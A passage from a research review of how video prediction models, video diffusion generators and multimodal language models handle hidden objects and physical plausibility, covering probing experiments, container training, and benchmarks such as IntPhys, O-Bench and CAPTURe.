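| Moving, ViT-H | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Moving, ViT-g (largest) | 98 | 17 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
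| Never drawn, moving mask, ViT-H | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stationary, ViT-L | 95 | 25 | 23 | 12 | 18 |
| Stationary, ViT-H | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 | 35 |
| Stationary, ViT-g | 100 | 12 | 27 | 3 | 25 |
| Never drawn, stationary mask, ViT-H | 67 | 23 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

All three models lost the moving ball almost at once. ViT-H kept the stationary ball in a fair share of scenes, but copying the last visible features would have kept it in 97 to 98 percent. The larger ViT-g did worse than ViT-H on the stationary ball. The size of the ball made little difference.

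Results were worst when the ball was inside a box. After the ball had spent about half a second in a moving box, ViT-H's prediction for the moment of opening was nearer to "present" in 5 percent of scenes. After two seconds, this was true in none of them. With a stationary box, the figure was never above 17 percent.

The prediction might also lean towards "present" because a ball had been somewhere in the scene. To test this, an "exit" control had another ball on the same row leave the frame exactly when the mask began or the box closed. For ViT-H, the results matched those for scenes that never contained a ball, so the weak trace of a hidden ball seems to be tied to the ball's position.

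The results also depend on how much of the scene is visible. V-JEPA 2's training masks covered the same area in every frame and hid about 90 percent of the clip, but the main test leaves most of each frame in view. Xie and Alanwar therefore masked a block ahead of the ball in every frame, gave the ball a longer visible approach and removed a random 90 percent of the surroundings. With ViT-H, the ball then read as "present" in at least 87 percent of scenes until 1.1 seconds after it entered the block, while the control fell to 2 percent after the first step. ViT-L and ViT-g still lost the ball within 0.3 seconds, so the finding that all three sizes lose it that quickly holds only when the rest of the scene is mostly visible.

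One explanation is that the predictor fills a gap from what surrounds it at the same instant, much like local completion. The researchers tested this by unmasking the ball's path for the last four frames, so that the ball reappeared at the end. This barely changed the prediction for most of the gap. Only the last hidden step moved towards "present", from 0 to 15 percent. In training, a masked block's neighbours were often visible at the same instant, which may have taught the predictor to rely on them. The researchers call this a hypothesis, and their later training experiments count against a simple version of it.

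All of these scenes come from one renderer and show rigid objects moving at a single speed. The researchers limit their main finding to synthetic scenes until someone runs a similar test on real footage of occlusion.

### Information that the encoder has and the predictor leaves out

The encoder doesn't seem to be the problem. A linear probe on its features always detected whether a visible ball was present, even one with a radius of 4 pixels. In clips where a box closed over the ball and moved on, a probe on the features of the closed box identified its contents with 91 to 100 percent accuracy for the remaining 3.5 seconds.

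Xie and Alanwar then took a probe trained on the encoder's features for a ball in view and applied it to the predictor's output for the opening box. The probe found the ball in 2 percent of scenes after half a second and in none after longer delays. Since the same probe works on the encoder's features, the gap between the encoder and the predictor can't be due only to testing the first with a trained probe and the second with a simple comparison of distances.

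This is a clear case of content that a probe can decode from a network but that is missing from its output. Researchers have reported related gaps in video diffusion models. But two details weaken the contrast. The encoder processes all the frames of a clip together, so the features of the closed box can draw directly on earlier frames that show the ball. High probe accuracy therefore shows that the information reaches the box's features, but not that the encoder stores it over time. The predictor also has a harder task. The encoder only has to mark the box as one that a ball went into, while the predictor has to turn this into what an open box would look like.

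The predictor's output does carry some information about the ball's history, but not in the form that the encoder uses for a visible ball. When the researchers trained a new probe on that output, it separated scenes with a boxed ball from the control scenes with 99 to 100 percent accuracy.

That may matter less for perception than it seems to. People keep only sparse records of hidden objects, and brain recordings suggest that these may not include what the object looks like. Fohs, Dobs and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Object Position, But Not Identity, Is Decodable During Object Permanence with MEG*, recorded the magnetic fields of eight people's brains while an object such as a bike or a chair moved behind a wall for 0.6 seconds. A classifier could identify the object while it was in view but not while it was hidden. A different classifier identified which of three stretches of the hidden path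 the object had reached with 42.9 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

In other trials, participants knew that the object would fall into a hole behind the wall. Their brain activity at first resembled that for an object that would reappear, but the resemblance faded later in the hidden period. This would be expected if the brain tracked the object only as far as the hole.

The small number of participants limits the evidence. Each position came at a different time after the object disappeared, so the classifier may partly have been decoding elapsed time. Fohs and colleagues also acknowledge that the brain might store identity in a form that their method can't detect. Aldegheri and colleagues, who used brain scans, could decode the outline of hidden furniture, so people probably retain more than position in some situations.

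V-JEPA 2's predictor could similarly represent where the ball is without representing its appearance. A probe trained to read the hidden ball's position from the predictor's internal activations would test this. But that information might be useless to a system that relies on the predicted features. Meta also built a version for robot planning, V-JEPA 2-AC, which uses the same encoder with a new predictor. Xie and Alanwar didn't test it, so their results don't show whether a robot using it would lose track of a hidden object.

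### VideoMAE and Cosmos

Two other kinds of video model also had trouble with hidden objects. VideoMAE, which learns to reconstruct missing pixels, kept almost no information about them. Its large version redrew the biggest ball for about 0.3 seconds and mostly failed to redraw the smaller ones.

Cosmos-Predict1-4B, from the chip company NVIDIA, predicts the next stretch of video from the earlier ones, so it can't fill a gap from later frames. Xie and Alanwar hid a ball in a box and compared how likely Cosmos rated two continuations, one with the ball in the opened box and one without it. They defined

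Memory = (log P(ball) − log P(no ball)) in the test scene − the same difference in a control scene

where P is the probability that Cosmos assigns. A positive value means that putting the ball in the box made the ball a more likely continuation than it was in the control.

| Box | Time hidden | Memory, compared with a box that never held a ball | Memory, compared with a ball that left the frame |
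|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.07 s | +35.8 | +20.7 |
| Stationary | 2.13 s | +38.7 | +18.7 |
| Moving | 1.07 s | +20.1 | −2.7 |
| Moving | 2.13 s | +18.2 | −10.3 |

Only the stationary box gives evidence that Cosmos links the ball to its container. Cosmos seems to remember the ball in every case when the only comparison is with an empty box, but the exit control shows that for the moving box this is just a general increase in the probability of a ball after one has appeared in the scene. The researchers have no explanation for the negative values. They ran Cosmos below its usual resolution, with 30 scenes per condition, so the pattern is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

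### Training a predictor to keep the ball

Predicting features may still be a good way to learn permanence. Xie and Alanwar trained only ViT-H's predictor for 3,000 steps on rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. The share of boxed balls read as "present" rose to 100 percent at every delay up to 2.9 seconds, while the controls stayed at or near 0. The test scenes came from the same renderer as the training scenes, but the predictor scored 85 to 97 percent when the backgrounds came from natural video.

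According to the researchers, the predictor learned a prior about containers. In a separate test without a box, they unmasked the end of the ball's path, revealing that it was empty. The trained predictor still favoured "present" for the first 1.6 seconds of the gap. A predictor trained on natural videos, with blocks masked from some moment until the end of the clip, revised its prediction when the path turned out to be empty. But it mostly placed the hidden ball where it had last been visible, not where it would have rolled.

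After continued training on natural video with its original kind of mask, V-JEPA 2 kept track of hidden balls for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds if they were moving, but didn't reliably keep track of stationary ones. The kind of mask alone therefore can't explain the original failure. The researchers also changed several other things at once, such as clip length and the share of the input that was hidden, and they don't know which of these mattered.

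Container training also raised ViT-H's score on the IntPhys benchmark from 84.2 to 93.3 percent. To test whether the model had improved because it had learned object permanence, the researchers trained other copies on similar scenes without the container masks. In one set the objects moved normally, in another nothing moved, and in the last every object jumped to a random position in each frame.

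| Training scenes | IntPhys, two context frames (%) | IntPhys, lowest surprise over several context lengths (%) | Moving ball read as "present" after 1.07 s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original ViT-H) | 84.2 | 70.0 | 3 |
| Normal motion | 94.3 | 93.3 | 88 |
| Nothing moves | 93.8 | 90.6 | 18 |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7 | 91.0 | 58 |

Training on normal motion but not on containers raised the benchmark score just as much, although the resulting model rarely kept a ball in a closed box. Training on scenes where no object persisted from one frame to the next also raised the score, so part of the improvement probably comes from adapting to rendered scenes. With two context frames, the model trained on motionless scenes scored nearly as high as the one trained on normal motion, but it was far worse at keeping a moving ball. The order of the last two rows depends on the scoring rule.

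For these models, then, a higher score on IntPhys is not good evidence of better object permanence, though this doesn't mean the benchmark is useless. The researchers' version of the second scoring rule, which Garrido and colleagues used, doesn't reproduce published scores for V-JEPA models. Their own test has a related weakness, because even the model trained on jumping objects kept a stationary ball in at least 88 percent of scenes. On this renderer, the test can't distinguish object permanence from familiarity with the scenes or copying.

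Container training made no clear difference on the harder IntPhys 2 benchmark. Adding memory to the model has helped only slightly so far. *HERA* (2026) attaches a small module that passes features from earlier frames to V-JEPA 2's frozen predictor. This raised the largest model's accuracy on IntPhys 2 from 52.6 to 54.4 percent.

### A coin in a closed hand

Xie and Alanwar also tested permanence with first-person videos of a real hand that opens, closes and opens again. They drew a coin on the palm in the frames before it closed. They masked the hand from the moment it reopened and compared the model's prediction with versions of the masked part that did and didn't show a coin.

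V-JEPA 2's encoder failed earlier here than it did with the rendered box. A probe detected the coin from the hand's features with 75 to 89 percent accuracy while the palm was open, but only 56 to 59 percent after the hand closed, which is close to chance.

The researchers first trained only the predictor, on clips where the coin either stayed in the hand or had never been there. On new clips, the prediction favoured a coin in 75 percent of cases where the coin had stayed and in none where there had never been one. But it also favoured a coin every time the coin had been visible and then disappeared 0.8 seconds before the hand closed. The predictor had learned a shortcut, that a hand which once held a coin will show one when it reopens. This rule fit the training clips because they never included a removed coin, and it made the results on the first two kinds of clip look like fairly good object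 permanence.

The researchers fixed this by also training the encoder and adding clips with removed coins and rendered containers. In the final version, the predictions favoured a coin in all eight held-out clips where it had stayed, and never where it had been removed or had never appeared. The results were similar for two people whose videos were not in the training data. These samples are tiny, as only three clips from one person and two from the other allowed a removed-coin version. The improvement carried over only partly to videos of magic tricks, and the training lowered accuracy on IntPhys to about 30 percent, well below chance.

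### Permanence in generated video

Zhang and colleagues trained object permanence into a model that generates video, which has to show the hidden object when it reappears. They wrote 150 programs that produce animated scenes in which objects go out of sight, enter containers, fall or collide. In one scene, two marked boxes close over different objects and swap places, and each object must come out of its own box. They made 1.5 million training clips and fine-tuned a 16-billion-parameter model to continue a clip from its first half.

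They then had 20 people compare videos from 14 models without knowing which model had made them. The trained model ranked first among the four that continue a given clip, and third overall. This is encouraging, but the 300 test scenes come from the same 150 programs as the training clips, so the test doesn't measure how well the ability transfers. The ranking also doesn't measure how often the best model gets the hidden object right.

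An object may also change while it is out of view. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by turning the camera away and back. For example, the first frame shows a cat on the floor, and the prompt says that it jumps onto the bed. When the camera returns, the cat should be on the bed. Across 23 video generators, the typical failure was to show the object in the state it was in when the camera turned away. The predictor trained on masked natural videos made a similar mistake when it left the rolling ball where it was last visible.

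Many of the generators kept the object in view, and only 2,073 of the 9,600 videos showed it leaving and returning clearly enough to judge. The generators did worse when the object had changed in place, for example by folding or tipping over, than when it had moved somewhere else. Larger models didn't reliably do better. In one family, the score for the returning object's state fell from 0.66 to 0.62 as the model grew from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers argue that the quality of the visible video only weakly predicts performance on this test, but the correlations they report, 0.60 to 0.79, are fairly strong.

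Stored memories don't necessarily solve this problem, because a record of where everything was can't by itself show what has happened since. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) tests whether processes continue while they are out of view, and reports that models that keep a memory or a 3D map of the scene are strongly biased towards static scenes.

A model scores these generators by answering questions about their videos. *World Observer* (2026) objects that such a model can tell whether an object's return looks natural, but not whether the object is where it would have moved to. Lu and colleagues checked their automatic scores against 2,547 human judgments, but people watching the same video can't know the true hidden path either. Rendered minimal pairs avoid this problem because the researchers know exactly where the ball is.

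Some failures may come from the software that runs a video model rather than from the model itself. Lin (2026), in *Persistent Computational State*, points out that this software often discards the model's internal state after each request, on the assumption that it can be recomputed. For some models it can't, so a scene may change between visits because the software has deleted the record of it. This could explain failures when a planner pauses a simulation and returns to it later, but it seems less likely to explain a cat that is still on the floor at the end of a single continuous clip.

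## Physical plausibility read from video diffusion models

V-JEPA 2's encoder held information about a boxed ball that its predictor left out of its estimates. Similarly, video generators often produce videos that break simple physical rules, but their internal states might still distinguish possible events from impossible ones. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) argue that video diffusion models "know more than they show". Their main evidence is that a linear probe on the models' internal states can tell possible clips from impossible ones.

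"Knowing more" could mean that the model's internal states contain information missing from its input or output, that they hold information in a form easier to read, or that the model uses this information to generate videos. A successful probe is direct evidence only that the information is easy to read.

### Running a generator backwards

A video diffusion model works on a compressed version of a video, called the latent, which a separate network produces. Like Stable Diffusion, it gradually turns random noise into a clean result, here a clean latent. At each step, a transformer outputs a velocity v, which gives the direction and rate at which the latent Z should change:

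Z(t + Δt) = Z(t) + Δt · v(Z(t), t)

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean). This process gives access only to the states behind videos that the model makes itself, while the experiment needs clips already known to be possible or impossible. Esmati and colleagues therefore started from the clean latent of a benchmark clip and ran the steps in reverse:

Z(t − Δt) = Z(t) − Δt · v(Z(t), t)

This is an approximation because an exact reversal would use the velocity at the noisier point, which the method hasn't reached yet. Running the model forwards from the recovered noise reproduced the clip with only minor flaws.

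They took 100 steps and recorded the output of every transformer block (a group of layers) at each step. They averaged each output over all tokens and trained a separate linear probe for each block and step on 60 percent of the clips, keeping the rest for testing.

### How well the probes did

The clips came from IntPhys and from InfLevel, a similar benchmark that also includes violations of gravity and solidity. Halfway between noise and video, accuracy averaged 81.27 percent for the generator WAN-1.3B and 71.36 percent for V-JEPA 2 ViT-L. Two other generators, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B, also outperformed all the V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE encoders in the comparison. A linear probe on the clean latent scored 50 percent, the same as guessing.

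The ten-point lead over V-JEPA 2 is hard to interpret because these scores are averages over all of a network's blocks. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) found that probes on V-JEPA 2 stayed near chance for the first third of the network, then rose to about 85 to 95 percent on IntPhys. A network that scored 50 percent in its first third and 90 percent in the rest would average only 77 percent. WAN-1.3B's best block reached 88.9 percent, so physical plausibility may be about equally readable from the best blocks of the two networks.

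Reverse sampling also gives the generator more computation. By the halfway point, the clip has gone through the transformer 50 times, while V-JEPA 2 processes it once. This could explain why probe accuracy fell from 82 to 57 percent when Esmati and colleagues took 20 steps instead of 100, even though the clip could still be reconstructed with mild loss of quality. They conclude that the physical signal belongs to the exact path the model follows from noise to video, but a coarser path also means fewer passes through the network. A more accurate solver partly restored accuracy at 20 steps. That solver normally runs the network twice per step, so the result fits both explanations.

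*Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (Tang, Zhong and Ding, 2026) added random noise to the latents of generated videos that people had rated for physical common sense, then probed CogVideoX-2B's activations in a single pass. A probe on the best layer ranked a plausible video above an implausible one 64 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the noisy latent. The activations also clustered strongly by which generator had made the video, so a probe could be relying on the generator rather than on plausibility. Probes trained and tested on videos from one generator still averaged 61 percent, but only 54 percent when applied to videos from another.

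The type of probe can also reverse the ranking of models. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compared linear probes with attentive ones, which can relate tokens from different times before answering. It used IntPhys 2 and Minimal Video Pairs, a set of similar-looking clips with opposite answers. On IntPhys 2, a scene counted as correct only if both possible clips scored higher than both impossible ones, which random scores would achieve about 17 percent of the time. On the pairs, both answers had to be right, so guessing would give 25 percent. The table shows results from the best layer of three of the models.

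| Model | IntPhys 2, linear (%) | IntPhys 2, attentive (%) | Video pairs, linear (%) | Video pairs, attentive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video (generator) | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |

The generator ranks first with linear probes and last with attentive ones. Esmati's result may therefore mean only that plausibility is easier to decode linearly from generators, which may contain no more information about it than the encoders do.

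### Hidden objects and other violations

The 81 percent average mixes object permanence with gravity, solidity and other physics. Esmati and colleagues report results by condition for IntPhys 2, where every scene involves occlusion. All the generators and encoders scored between roughly 55 and 68 percent on it. The generators were slightly ahead on solidity, LTX-2B was best on continuity, and the encoders led on whether objects keep their properties. Neither kind of model stood out on permanence. The high scores on the easier benchmarks therefore don't carry over to the scenes that test hidden objects most directly.

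Joseph and colleagues broke down the encoders' IntPhys results by type of violation. Accuracy rose about a third of the way through the network for object permanence, changes of shape and discontinuous paths. A model that detected only visible violations would score at most about 75 percent. V-JEPA 2's middle layers scored higher, so they probably also contain some information about hidden objects.

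The layers at that depth may be where the network starts to relate frames over time, rather than where it represents physics in particular. A probe for whether a clip's frames had been shuffled improved at the same depth, while probes for counting objects and classifying photographs did not. Speed was readable from the earliest layers, but the direction of motion became readable only at this depth.

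Joseph and colleagues also found that the directions in activation space that the probes used for motion and for plausibility overlapped no more than random directions would. They take this as evidence against the network reusing a single set of physical variables for every task, as a physics engine would. However, a network could calculate plausibility from motion and represent the result along a new direction, so low overlap doesn't show that the two are independent.

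### Comparing the probe with the model's own estimate

A diffusion model's activations also determine a guess at the finished sample. If the model has learned straight paths from noise to video, this guess is

Estimate = Z(t) + (1 − t) · v(Z(t), t)

which is where the latent would end up if it kept its current velocity. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, points out that this makes the usual comparison unfair. The velocity comes from the same activations that the probe reads, so anything the estimate reveals about the finished sample must also be available from the activations and the noisy input. Writing I for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, and y for a property of the finished sample:

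I(y; estimate) ≤ I(y; activations, noisy input) ≤ I(y; noisy input, prompt)

The second inequality holds because activations can't contain information that the whole input lacks. A linear probe may still do better on the activations than on the estimate or the input, because processing can make information easier to read. For example, a number's digits determine whether it is prime, but you can't tell from a simple weighted sum of them. A useful comparison tests whether a readout of the activations can recover information that an equally flexible and well-tuned readout of the estimate can't.

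Ghorbani tested this on MDM and MotionDiffuse, which turn a sentence such as "a person jumps forward" into a moving skeleton. Physical properties can be calculated directly from the positions of the joints, so the labels don't depend on people's judgments. Ghorbani recorded thousands of complete runs, tuned linear and small neural-network readouts on held-out prompts, and measured

Gain = R²(estimate and layer together) − R²(estimate alone)

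where R² is the share of variation that a readout predicts. The table shows R² a fifth of the way through denoising. "Calculated from estimate" means working out the property directly from the skeleton in the estimate. MDM has two versions, which take 50 and 1,000 steps.

| Property and model | Calculated from estimate | Layer, linear probe | Estimate, tuned | Layer, tuned | Both, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
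| Balance, MDM (50) | 0.784 | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 |
| Balance, MDM (1,000) | 0.655 | 0.720 | 0.779 | 0.765 | 0.777 |
| Balance, MotionDiffuse | 0.124 | 0.620 | 0.823 | 0.700 | 0.823 |
| Fall rate, MDM (50) | 0.152 | 0.374 | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 |
| Fall rate, MDM (1,000) | 0.161 | 0.273 | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.363 |
| Fall rate, MotionDiffuse | 0.289 | 0.326 | 0.365 | 0.326 | 0.390 |

The advantage for balance disappears with tuned readouts, although the first two columns seem to show hidden knowledge in every row. For balance and for whether the body is in the air, adding a layer to the estimate gained at most 0.01. To check whether the procedure could detect a small gain, Ghorbani planted an artificial signal in a layer that should have raised R² for balance by only 0.005. The procedure detected it, so the absence of a gain from the real layers is informative.

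The rate at which a jumping body falls is the exception. Adding a layer raised R² by about 0.08 in both versions of MDM, but the gain shrank to 0.04 by 40 percent of the way through and to less than 0.02 by 60 percent. In MotionDiffuse the gain was 0.025 and disappeared in one of two repeat fits. MDM's layers therefore seem to contain some information about the coming fall that can't yet be read from its estimate.

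The estimate's readout had some help from physical quantities calculated from the skeleton. Without them, it only tied with the layer on balance in MDM. But anyone can calculate these quantities from what the model shows, so using them seems fair. A bigger limit is that skeletons are much simpler than video. The 50-step runs also take little enough compute to repeat thousands of times, which helps with tuning. Ghorbani names the same comparison in a video generator as the next test, and it could still favour Esmati and colleagues.

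### What the compressed video already contains

Because the latent scored at chance, Esmati and colleagues infer that the transformer itself constructs the plausibility signal. Ghorbani tested the clean latents of Wan 2.1, the family that includes WAN-1.3B, on 360 IntPhys clips. A readout had to score the possible clip in each pair higher than the impossible one.

Linear readouts stayed near chance, at 50 to 54 percent, even when their input preserved the order of the frames and a coarse 4-by-4 grid of positions. Ghorbani then calculated the absolute change in each grid cell from one latent frame to the next. A linear readout of these absolute changes scored 77.9 percent, and adding the grid itself raised the score to 79.6 percent. A readout of the signed changes scored 52.2 percent.

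The absolute value could matter if, for example, a vanishing ball changes a feature by +3 when the ball is darker than the wall and by −3 when it is lighter. Over many clips these changes average to zero, so a linear readout cannot capture a general rule, but the absolute change is 3 in both cases.

So the latent contains information about plausibility, and the failure of a linear probe was not evidence that it was missing. The transformer may still make that information much easier to use. On single clips, Ghorbani's readout reached 62.1 percent, well below the 81 percent that Esmati and colleagues report for the transformer, although their figure also covers InfLevel. Later layers can use only the information they can extract, so making it easier to extract would be a contribution even if the transformer creates no new information.

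The same distinction applies to gravity. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, probed three larger generators on simulated clips of balls. From a single latent frame, a linear probe for the strength of gravity had an R² of 0.07 to 0.12 on the clean latent and 0.41 to 0.81 on the activations. The transformer gathers evidence from many frames into the activations for a single frame, but the whole latent already contains that evidence, since one could decode it into a video, track the falling ball and calculate gravity.

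Ghorbani's readout also scored about 80 percent on the object permanence clips, but it probably didn't detect hidden objects. If a ball disappears behind a screen, nothing visible changes at that moment. The possible and impossible clips share the same frames, so the frame-to-frame changes in the two possible clips add up to the same total as those in the two impossible ones. Ignoring any effect of the compression, a linear readout of these changes would get exactly half of the comparisons right. The success of Ghorbani's readout must therefore come mostly from visible events. The transformer's attention can connect frames from before and after an object passes behind the screen, so scoring hidden violations separately would be a much better test of what attention adds.

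### Does the generator use what the probe reads?

Esmati and colleagues tried to find out by corrupting one block at a time. They generated a video, then generated it again from the same starting noise while adding random noise to that block's output at every step. They ran both videos backwards through the model and measured

Surprise = probe score for "impossible" − probe score for "possible"

A rise in surprise means that corrupting the block lowered the probe's plausibility score for the video. In WAN-1.3B, corrupting the first nine or so blocks had the largest effect, although plausibility was easiest to read at block 22 of 30. In LTX-2B, corrupting early and late blocks had the largest effect.

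This shows that the blocks affect the video, but not that the model uses the information the probe reads. Noise in an early block damages everything computed after it, and the probe may be responding to a generally degraded picture. A more informative test would remove only the direction the probe reads and compare the result with removing a random direction.

Joseph and colleagues intervened more selectively in V-JEPA 2. In the layers where plausibility becomes readable, they blocked attention between patches close together in time. Probe accuracy on plausibility fell from 78.3 to 51.9 percent, while accuracy at classifying photographs fell only from 33.7 to 30.3 percent. Local attention over time therefore helps produce the plausibility signal, but this experiment too measures only what a probe can read and doesn't show whether or how the model uses it.

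*LikePhys* (2025) compares how accurately a video diffusion model removes noise from physically valid and invalid clips. A smaller error on the valid clip means the model assigns it a higher likelihood. The method measures this preference directly from the model's output, so it doesn't need a trained probe.

Kneifl and colleagues provide the best evidence that the models use the information a probe finds in them. They took starting noise that led to a ball rolling left and pushed the model's activations towards the pattern their probe associated with rolling right. This reversed the ball's direction more often than prompting for a rightward roll, which worked in 30 percent of cases for Wan 2.1, 4 percent for Open-Sora 2.0 and 1.7 percent for CogVideoX-1.5. Pushing towards the leftward pattern never produced a rightward roll.

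However, the pattern had a separate value for every position and time in the video, so it could have acted as a template for where a right-rolling ball appears in each frame, without changing any general representation of direction. Applying one vector to every token would have been better evidence for such a representation if it had worked, but it didn't.

The balls in these experiments also stayed in view. Kneifl and colleagues found that the physical information was concentrated in the tokens at the ball's position, which made up 1 to 2 percent of the total. If the ball rolled behind a wall, the tokens at its position would correspond to the wall. Probing those tokens for the ball's speed would test whether the generator still represents the hidden ball. Steering them and checking whether the ball comes out on the other side would test whether the video depends on that representation.

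## Multimodal language models asked about hidden objects

Multimodal language models answer in words, so researchers can ask them about the hidden part of a scene, even when the models are commercial and outsiders can't inspect their activations. But a written answer is harder to interpret than a drawn shape, because the model can reach it in several ways.

Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a car with a bush in front of one wheel and asked how many wheels the car has. It could infer from the picture that there is a wheel behind the bush, but it could also answer "four" because cars have four wheels or because the other answer choices are implausible. Kanade and Ganu (2026) point out in *Do You See Me* that models sometimes answer correctly despite misinterpreting crucial parts of the image. General knowledge can also mislead a model. When Yun and Yang asked their language model to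 describe the hidden parts of objects, it sometimes included things that suited the scene but weren't in the picture.

### O-Bench

In August 2025, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Visible*, introduced O-Bench, a set of 4,588 multiple-choice questions about 1,365 images. They made the images as follows:

1. They chose objects in ordinary photographs that nothing covered and that the edge of the picture didn't cut off.
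2. GPT-4o suggested something else that might plausibly appear in the scene, and an image generator drew it on a transparent background.
3. They pasted the new object into the photograph ten times at random sizes, and GPT-4o picked the most natural result.
4. They went through the resulting 40,000 images by hand and kept only the convincing ones.

As in the segmentation datasets with pasted occluders, the original photograph shows what the added object hides. In some images the added object doesn't overlap the original object at all, so "no" can be the right answer to a question about whether something is partly hidden.

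The table shows accuracy in percent for two of the 22 models. The human scores come from three volunteers, who each answered a different set of 500 questions.

| Question | Guessing | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this object partly hide that one? | 50 | 76.8 | 84.5 | 97.0 |
| Is this object partly hidden? | 50 | 72.6 | 76.7 | 96.7 |
| Which description fits the whole object? | 25 | 53.5 | 66.3 | 91.3 |
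| Questions that combine the whole object with its context | 25 | 34.2 | 51.1 | 84.0 |
| What share of the object is hidden? | 25 | 26.3 | 32.5 | 79.0 |
| Average | 35 | 52.7 | 62.2 | 89.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average of any model, 27.4 points below people. The rows are hard to compare directly because guessing does better on yes-or-no questions. One can correct for this with

Corrected score = (accuracy − guessing) / (100 − guessing)

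Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 53 percent on noticing that an object is partly hidden and 55 percent on choosing the correct description of the whole object. A model that works out the hidden parts would probably do better at noticing that they exist than at describing the whole object. Some of the correct descriptions may therefore come from knowing what such objects usually look like, or from the visible part alone.

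Larger models didn't reliably do better. InternVL3 scored 51.2 percent with 38 billion parameters and 51.0 with 78 billion. Three models did about 5 points better on average when they reasoned at length before answering. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy at judging whether one named object hides another from 72.6 to 82.1 percent, but barely changed its accuracy at judging whether an object was partly hidden at all (76.6 and 76.9 percent). This may mean that reasoning helps when the question names the occluder but doesn't help models notice one.

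Liu and colleagues describe three common kinds of error. The first is a tendency to deny occlusion. Most of the open-source models recognised fewer than half of the partly hidden objects as such. When those models misjudged how much of an object was hidden, they underestimated it 61.1 percent of the time on average. The tendency to answer "no" could partly come from the question's wording, since a model might not count a small overlap as occlusion. Asking whether the object is completely visible, so that "yes" would deny occlusion, would help to check this.

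Averaged over all the models, accuracy at choosing the right description also fell as more of the object was hidden, from 57.3 percent when less than a fifth was hidden to 36.8 percent when at least two fifths were. One question concerned a sign that was 44 percent hidden, and its options combined a circular or semi-circular wheelchair symbol with an angular or rounded figure. Only one of the 22 models chose correctly, while random guessing would have produced five or six correct answers. Something therefore seems to have biased the models toward the wrong options, perhaps the visible part of the sign or the usual design of such signs.

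The last weakness was in judging quantities. The models averaged 27.3 percent accuracy when estimating how much of an object was hidden, barely above guessing. Only two models correctly answered that a partly hidden truck had 12 tyres. But a model can fill in the hidden part of a truck and still miscount its tyres, and people also scored lowest on estimating how much of an object was hidden.

### Counting behind a black box

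Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (April 2025) introduced *CAPTURe*, a benchmark that tests only counting. They took pictures of objects in a regular pattern, such as cans in a grid, and covered some of the objects with a black box. They told the model to assume that the pattern continued behind the box and asked for the total number of objects. The benchmark contains 924 photographs, with an average of 61 objects each, and 1,250 synthetic pictures of 5 to 15 dots or squares. Every picture also has a version without the box.

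The error for a set of pictures is

Error = 100 × average of |true number − answer| / (true number + answer)

For example, GPT-4o answered 23 for a picture of 19 bottle caps, which gives 100 × 4/42, or 9.5. An answer of zero or a reply with no usable number gives 100.

| Model | Photographs, no box | Photographs, with box | Synthetic, no box | Synthetic, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.34 | 14.75 | 5.90 | 9.71 |
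| InternVL2 | 26.17 | 32.90 | 16.44 | 17.57 |
| Molmo | 25.90 | 32.49 | 8.40 | 17.73 |
| Qwen2-VL | 18.96 | 29.33 | 6.63 | 11.74 |

The box increased every model's error, but most of the error on photographs was present even without the box. Three undergraduates who answered 100 questions of each kind had errors of 3.79 on photographs with the box and 0.92 on the synthetic pictures, so people find the task easy.

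If the numbers from 5 to 15 are equally common in the synthetic images, answering "10" every time without looking at the picture gives an error of about 14. The four models averaged 14.19 with the box. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL did better than this constant guess, but the other two did worse, partly because of the penalty for unusable replies. GPT-4o often answered 8, 9, 10 or 12, while InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL favoured 5 and 10.

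The other strategy is to count the visible objects perfectly and ignore the hidden ones. For an average synthetic picture, with 10 objects of which 2.73 are hidden, this gives an error of about 16. Molmo comes close to this. When the researchers let it try again after an unusable reply, its error was 2.88 without the box and 15.85 with it. Molmo was trained to count by pointing at objects, so it may have no way to count an object it can't point to.

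Pothiraj and colleagues also tested CountGD, a specialised network that counts only visible objects. On 149 photographs outside its training data, its error was 3.15 without the box and 10.34 with it, lower than any language model's. Giving the language models CountGD's count improved their results, but overall they still did worse than CountGD alone. The language models' estimates of the hidden objects therefore seem to have added more error than they removed.

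Failure to recognise the pattern doesn't explain much of this, at least for the better models. With the box covering part of the pattern, Qwen2-VL correctly chose between a rectangle, a triangle and a circle 86 percent of the time, and GPT-4o 79 percent. But a model can recognise a rectangle without working out how many rows and columns it has. Given an image of 20 bread rolls partly covered by a box, GPT-4o described a four-by-four grid and answered 16.

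### Supplying the positions in text

Pothiraj and colleagues gave the models the objects' coordinates in text to separate the difficulty of counting from the difficulty of occlusion. One version listed only the visible objects, and another also listed the hidden ones. They also replaced the black box with an image generator's guess at what was behind it. The table shows the errors on photographs.

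| What the model receives | GPT-4o | InternVL2 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture with box | 14.75 | 32.90 | 29.33 |
| Picture with box, visible positions | 9.20 | 25.13 | 17.70 |
| Picture with box, all positions | 2.93 | 17.48 | 9.62 |
| Picture with box filled in by a generator | 15.89 | 31.12 | 22.64 |
| Original picture | 13.34 | 26.17 | 18.96 |

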